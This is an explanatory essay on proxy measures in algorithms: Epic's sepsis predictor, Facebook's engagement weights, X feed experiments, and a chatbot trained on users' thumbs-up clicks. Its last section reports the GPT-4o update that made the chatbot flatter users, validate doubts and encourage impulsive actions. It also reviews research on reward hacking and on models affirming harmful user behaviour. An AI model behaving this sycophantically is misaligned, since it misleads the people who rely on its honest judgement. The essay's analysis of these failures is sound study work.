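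The 2021 test stopped counting predictions once a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act before then. An American quality measure encourages them to treat sepsis early, which makes leakage more likely. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested the model with an earlier stopping point. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

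| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model can look excellent or useless depending on the evaluator's cutoff time. Only the last row comes close to measuring what a hospital cares about, whether the model can find patients whom doctors have not yet noticed.

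Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since any model has less information to use earlier in a stay. To check this, the researchers built a simple comparison model from data such as vital signs and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. As a rough guide, more than half of the Epic model's decline might have happened without leakage. The method may also slightly understate performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients who never needed treatment often had more time to reach a high one.

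None of this makes the model a useful early warning at Michigan. If it could have found many unnoticed cases there, its score before treatment should have been clearly above 0.5.

### Epic's reply and the evidence from other hospitals

Epic disputed the 2021 findings and denied that the model was secret. It said hospital administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read the model's accuracy figures online, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. If so, the model was opaque mainly to patients and outside researchers. Epic's customers had more information than Houston's school district, which could not see how SAS rated its teachers, but hundreds of hospitals still adopted the sepsis model.

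After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson said that other organisations had used the same model in different ways and published evidence of better outcomes for patients (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Some good evidence supports this. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where the model's warnings went to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the group with warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A weak prediction can still be useful if it makes a busy team act faster. However, Kamran's team cites another study that found patients did not get antibiotics sooner.

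Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Michigan's academic hospital may therefore have been a hard test for the model, but it is also the kind of hospital where an early warning could save many lives.

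Hospitals may also have had a financial reason to adopt the model. Casey Ross of the health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had given some health systems as much as $1 million for using its tools, including its prediction models. Such a payment rewards a hospital for using a model whether or not it helps patients.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and replaces billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

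The new version's performance also dropped much less when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. At Michigan its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The 2024 study defined sepsis differently, so its figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but such a small drop suggests that Epic fixed most of the leakage.

False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next 12 hours. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic says the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

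The new label still depends partly on doctors' decisions. The researchers counted an infection as suspected if there was a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a case. The model's alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the older model.

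The label may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore predict that moment well and still warn only after a good doctor would have begun treatment.

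Epic said in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How researchers got the data

Both faults came to light without anyone publishing a formula. Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital's scores for each patient, along with medical records and bills, so they could compare how many illnesses patients with equal scores had. If they had used only the cost data, the model would have looked fair.

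The Michigan researchers worked for a hospital that ran Epic's software, so they didn't need Epic's help to match the stored scores with the times when doctors ordered tests and drugs. Most outsiders can't do this, because patient records are confidential and the scores stay inside the hospital. Such checks therefore depend on a hospital being willing to examine a product it has already bought and to publish an embarrassing result.

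### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the standards for certified medical-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Certified products support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*.

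That rule required developers to disclose how they had designed and tested any prediction tool they supplied with certified software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to nutrition labels. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

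A year later, ONC proposed abolishing the requirement, and it abolished it in a final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, certification no longer requires developers to provide model cards or follow the risk-management requirements for prediction tools. Some developers will still have duties under customer contracts, medical-device regulation or anti-discrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

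ONC argues that the cards took up developers' time and did little for patients. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information, and its proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The health department estimates that the whole rule, which also drops many unrelated requirements, will save more than $1.5 billion. The savings are unlikely to lower prices for hospitals, because ONC assumes that developers will invest them in new technology (Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

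The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the model cards (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*). Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet the tools themselves (Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched*, 2026). ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule.

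A hospital's analysts can read a model card before the hospital buys the product. If a single line on the card showed that a score predicts cost, or uses antibiotics as an input, they would know what to test. Removing the cards makes that work harder, although ONC is probably right that few doctors read them during a shift. Keeping the cards would not have been enough, though, since Epic's customers could apparently already see the inputs to its sepsis model.

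Local testing is a stronger safeguard, but many hospitals don't do it. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of hospitals with prediction models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run these checks, so the loss of standard disclosures will probably affect patients at poorer hospitals most.

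## Facebook's ranking of posts by expected interaction

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts using a proxy, much as the hospital scores used medical bills as a stand-in for illness. The company says it wants people to see posts they find worthwhile, but the ranking depends on how likely they are to like, share or comment on each one. Unlike patients, who do not fall ill to change their risk scores, publishers can change what they post to rank higher.

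### How a feed ranker scores a post

When someone opens Facebook, friends, groups and publishers have usually posted far more than that person will read. For each post, a trained model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, the number of points Facebook has given that action, and adds up the results:

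score = P(like) × weight of a like + P(comment) × weight of a comment + …

Facebook then sorts the posts from highest score to lowest. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that it repeats this each time a user refreshes the feed. The company has said that its software can use more than 10,000 signals to make the predictions.

The model learns the probabilities from records of people's past behaviour. The company's staff set the weights, and these determine which kinds of behaviour the feed rewards.

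### The 2018 weights

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised the feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking would favour posts that start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than talking to friends, and that he expected users to spend less time on Facebook.

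The company also had a commercial reason. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

An internal note gives the points for the first half of 2018, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

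| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same values except for event replies, which they list at both 5 and 30 points. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

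Staff put the first version together in just over a month. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Staff also studied experiments in which some people's posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts those people would write. The weights therefore partly measured how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, rather than how much readers valued what they read. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document did not mention asking users about the content of posts.

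### How an argument outranks useful advice

Suppose the ranker has to place two posts in one person's feed, a nurse's advice on recognising heatstroke and a post insulting cyclists. Readers asked to rate the posts out of 10 would give the advice 8 and the insult 3. The following table shows the reactions the model predicts, and its last row applies the 2018 weights.

| | Heatstroke advice | Insult to cyclists |
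|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of a significant comment | 1% | 6% |
| Expected points | 0.70 | 2.15 |

The insult scores three times as high as the advice, almost entirely because of comments, which contribute 1.80 of its 2.15 points. The formula gives a furious comment as many points as a grateful one. If emoji reactions were removed from the formula, the insult would still lead by 1.85 to 0.50, and the advice would overtake it only if a comment were worth less than three likes.

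The closeness multiplier could help. If only strangers argued under the insult, its score would fall to about 0.65, just below the score for the same advice shared among friends. The multiplier was also the part of the formula closest to what survey respondents had said they valued.

### Publishers and parties adapt

Posts near the top of the feed get more readers, so publishers make more posts like the ones that do well there. Facebook then trains its ranking models on people's responses to this new mix. The training data includes many examples of people arguing over provocative posts but few of people enjoying the quieter ones that the feed rarely showed, and the models' predictions can stay accurate even as the feed gets worse.

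In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising it or arguing about race. Articles about animals and self-care got little attention.

Peretti had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But that November, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and found the same pattern for other popular publishers.

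Political parties also told Facebook that the new ranking had made their campaigning more negative. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% because of the change, and parties in Spain said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their attacks on opponents. Nieman Lab described a 2019 report by the tracking company NewsWhip that found more articles on divisive topics and many pages dominated by angry reactions, but warned that this content might have risen without the new ranking.

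Facebook acted against crude gaming by telling publishers that it might demote posts that simply asked for likes or comments, according to *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates*. But in the same advice, it encouraged news that people could disagree about. Until late 2020, a comment containing only a full stop still counted 15 times as much as a like.

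### What Facebook's own researchers found

Most of this became public in 2021 because Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to US authorities and the press. The documents show that the new measure largely achieved its business purpose. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. However, many users told Facebook's data scientists in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse.

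The documents differ on whether people spent more or less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz cite tests from August 2018 in which people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a note from November 2019 that says people spent more time looking at their feeds. The tests and the note may be based on different measurements.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019 they found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. That year a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a small number scored as high as a billion. Facebook usually penalised a harmful post by halving its score, which made no practical difference to a post with a billion points.

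Staff proposed several remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the model expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health information in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She reported that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to improve users' well-being, but a drop in MSI could now block a change meant to protect them.

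Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to four in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises how Merrill and Oremus's headline presents these weights. The headline does make it sound as if Facebook rewarded anger in particular, when "love" and "haha" had the same weight and people clicked "love" about 26 times as often as "angry". In the 2018 formula, comments counted for far more than any emoji. Still, when the weight went to zero after three years, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

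Facebook said it had tested several versions of the 2018 measure before launch, and that the measure was not a "sea change" because the company already counted likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with them. However, the team's main proposals would have changed the ranking itself, and executives rejected some of them.

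### Who gained and who knew the weights

Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers, so it benefited when people kept coming back. Advertisers wanted that attention too, though many presumably did not want their products to appear beside an ugly argument. Publishers wanted visits to their own websites, but the 2018 change sharply reduced traffic to some of them. In the first half of that year, traffic fell 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local community forums. Some users wanted only news of their friends, while others wanted politics. Facebook's staff disagreed about whether anger was always bad, because it can help a protest movement against a corrupt government.

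The company kept the weights secret, and often said that publishing them would help people with bad intentions. It also misled users. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more of it.

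Publishers and political parties could watch their own traffic to work out roughly what the ranking system rewarded, but ordinary users had no comparable way to learn how their clicks affected it. The secrecy therefore probably did more to mislead users than to stop professionals from gaming the system.

### The 2020 election experiments

Facebook's internal research mostly shows which posts attracted which reactions. To find out whether the ranking changes people's attitudes, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen users. University researchers did this with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, during the 2020 US election.

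Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. These users spent 37% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Switching to the chronological feed therefore reduced their time by about a fifth.

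The chronological feed also changed what users saw. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, but political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. A chronological feed removes the ranker's penalties along with its rewards, and Tech Policy Press published an argument that this makes it a poor alternative.

None of this significantly changed people's political knowledge or their affective polarisation (how much they dislike supporters of the other party). The experiment was large enough to detect an average change in polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

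Two related experiments also found no effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues report reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. In the other, researchers removed reshared posts from users' feeds, which cut political news by more than half and reduced users' knowledge of the news.

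In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not, on their own, cause harmful polarisation. The experiments support the narrower claim that changing one person's feed for a few months has little effect on polarisation. Affective polarisation in the US grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades, or roughly 0.03 a year, so an experiment lasting a few months could miss the feed's effect even if the feed had caused all of the recent growth. Facebook is unlikely to have had so large a role, however, because the growth began long before the company existed.

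Meta could not veto the findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Experiments on Twitter and X

The best evidence on whether people want the posts that a ranker selects comes from Twitter, now called X. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. A journal published the study in 2025.

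The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards either the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side, by 0.24. Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore increased use of the site while showing people political posts they wanted less, which is direct evidence of proxy drift.

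Asking users what they want has its own problems. The researchers also built a feed from the tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less criticism of the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with more posts to choose from might do better.

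Participants also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They answered straight after each tweet, so the result does not show whether the effect lasted.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured attitudes after a week of changed feeds on X. It was run in summer 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight themes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked those that expressed at least four. The extension moved the marked posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

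People who saw fewer such posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the national trend. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The extension had no statistically significant effect on how often people reshared or liked posts, or on how much time they spent on X.

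*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested X's own ranking. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. They analysed users separately according to which feed they had used before the experiment.

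Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the ranking on made views on policy and current news more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect on the other 3,759 people.

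The difference may come from whom people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People new to it began following conservative activists, and people who leave it still see posts from the accounts they followed while using it. This could explain why turning the ranking off in the 2020 experiments did so little. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The result does not show that counting clicks and replies pushes feeds to the right, because the ranking also depends on other choices by X and its owner.

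### Whether ranking changes attitudes

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on affective polarisation, but Gauthier and colleagues and Guess and colleagues did not. The size of the change to the feed may explain much of this difference. Uncivil posts made up about 3.2% of Facebook feeds in 2020, so the chronological feed removed only about 1.4% of what people saw, and it also added political content. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of a category that made up 10.6% of the average feed. Their experiment shows that this kind of content can affect how people feel about opponents, but not how much X's normal ranking does so.

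Ranking by engagement clearly changes what people see and how long they stay on the platform. The 2026 study is good evidence that a ranked feed can also change opinions on particular issues. There is still only weak evidence that ranking, as companies run it, makes people dislike their political opponents more.

All these experiments probably miss the effect of publishers adapting. Both the treated and control groups saw posts from people writing for a ranked feed. If the Polish party did make 80% of its posts negative, its followers would see mostly negative posts in a chronological feed too.

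### Disclosure under EU law and X's published code

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. It does not require them to publish numerical weights. If the rule had applied in 2018, Facebook could probably have complied by saying that comments counted for more than likes because conversations are meaningful, without revealing that the ratio was 30 to 1.

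Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user, assess the risks their recommender systems create for society, and pay for an independent audit every year. Regulators can order them to explain how their ranking works. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data to study these risks. This access is probably more useful than the public descriptions, because researchers can compare what the ranker predicted with what users say they value. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

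Twitter had gone further than the law requires in one respect when it published much of its ranking code in spring 2023, along with the weights for ten predicted actions. A like was worth 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with was worth 75, and a report of abuse was worth minus 369. Outsiders could see that a reply was worth 27 likes, close to Facebook's ratio for a significant comment in 2018.

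The company did not release the trained model or its data, so nobody outside could calculate why one tweet had ranked above another. Platforms can also change their rankings at any time without telling anyone. When X published the code for a newer system in January 2026, it left out the weights. Milli and colleagues had finished collecting their data weeks before the 2023 release. They asked users about the political tweets the ranker chose and learned that users did not want them, which published code could not have shown.

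## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

Training a chatbot on people's reactions changes the content itself, because the chatbot writes its own answers, whereas Facebook's ranker chose among posts that people had already written. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. This used people's approval as a proxy for the goal of helping them, and the chatbot became noticeably more flattering.

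### From comparisons to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then usually train it on human feedback.

This begins with people comparing two answers to the same question and choosing the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula links the scores to people's choices:

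chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. If one leads by a point, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances match people's choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model can score millions of answers, more than people have time to read.

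Suppose people compare a chatbot's responses to business plans with a serious flaw, and they prefer praise to criticism 60% of the time. An accurate reward model will give praise a lead of 0.41 points. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealised version of the last training step, which multiplies the odds of praise by e^(strength × lead). The strength depends on how heavily the developer penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting model. If the chatbot originally praised half the plans, a strength of 10 raises the odds of praise from even to about 58 to 1, so it now praises 98% of them. This happens even though people preferred criticism 40% of the time and the reward model predicted their choices perfectly.

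### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or to agree with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI first explained the episode on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributing it to too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the chatbot's memory and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

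A small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 4 and 9. If clicks make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The flattering answer takes the lead when clicks reach about 29% of the total. Below that level, a developer who looked only at the winning answer would see no problem. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

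Users' clicks also differ from paid raters' comparisons. A user may have written the business plan that the chatbot is assessing, while a paid rater has no stake in it. Users also usually see only one answer, so their clicks can't show whether a more critical answer would have been more useful.

### Why the tests looked good

Before launch, OpenAI ran the update on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

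None of these checks specifically measured flattery. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the update had used to train the model. A chatbot could therefore do well in the test because it flattered users more.

The best warning came from expert testers who talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

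The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

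The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to offer a choice of personalities. The promise to block launches is the most useful, because it lets human judgement overrule the proxy.

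### What outsiders could not check

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. The second account was unusually frank, but outsiders could not check most of it. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, the results of the A/B test or the testers' comments, and nobody outside the company could run new tests on the April version after OpenAI withdrew it.

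The two accounts also leave unclear whether OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks before the update. The first describes using them as an established practice, while the second says the update introduced an additional reward signal based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way. OpenAI also did not say which "usage patterns" it tracked in A/B tests. The newsletter Interconnects took them to include the time people spent with the chatbot. If so, flattery that kept people talking would have improved the test results.

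OpenAI gave only an "early assessment" of the cause and did not say how much each change had contributed. It also admitted that it had said too little about the update in its release notes. The change in the chatbot's answers was obvious to users within days, but a slower or milder change would be much harder to notice because each person sees only their own conversations.

### When further optimisation makes answers worse

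In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the standard experiment on optimising too hard against a reward model. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a chatbot against one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

In the simplest method, called best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the chosen ones move from what the chatbot would normally write. Researchers measure this distance as a divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows the formula

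true reward = d(α − βd)

where α describes the early gain and β the damage that grows with optimisation. The following table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2, and by d = 4 all the benefit is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, d(α − β log d), which falls more slowly.

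Noise alone can't explain the decline. They attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in that data, so the reward model learns to favour length even beyond the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline, and a larger chatbot did not make it worse.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well too.

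Gao and colleagues optimised a fixed proxy more and more strongly, while OpenAI says it changed the proxy, so the GPT-4o update may have been a different kind of failure. Stopping training earlier can prevent the damage from over-optimising a fixed proxy, but it does not correct a proxy that rewards flattery from the start.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether any proxy is safe no matter how an optimiser pursues it. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if one way of behaving can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no two ways of behaving are ranked in opposite orders like this, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

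"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room completely or leave it, this proxy is unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower score for the owner. Any two different proxy scores are at least one point apart, and the kitchen adds at most one point, so it can cancel the difference but not reverse it.

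That changes if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, it averages 0.5 both on the proxy and in value to the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy now gives the worse behaviour a higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If the possible behaviours include a continuous range in every direction, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all behaviours identically or one of them scores every behaviour the same. Otherwise, some small change in behaviour will raise one average reward and lower the other, because each is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation.

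If the set of possible behaviours is finite, a useful unhackable proxy does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this second theorem by adding the condition that the behaviours' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line.

The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A chatbot chooses its words by probability, so its range of behaviours is probably the kind that makes hacking possible. But the definition is so strict that it counts even a tiny reversal that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

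*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the system worse than it was at the start. This is closer to what a developer needs to know. In the best-of-n example, the true reward starts to fall after d = 2, but hacking in this sense begins only after d = 4.

### How much current chatbots flatter people

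Language models were sycophantic before the GPT-4o update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes earlier work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues later found a likely cause in the training data, where people comparing answers sometimes favoured ones that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful.

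*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all these posters were at fault, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not. Reddit votes are an imperfect standard and probably reflect American norms. The models also endorsed the action in 47% of their responses to statements about harmful behaviour such as deception, which is harder to excuse.

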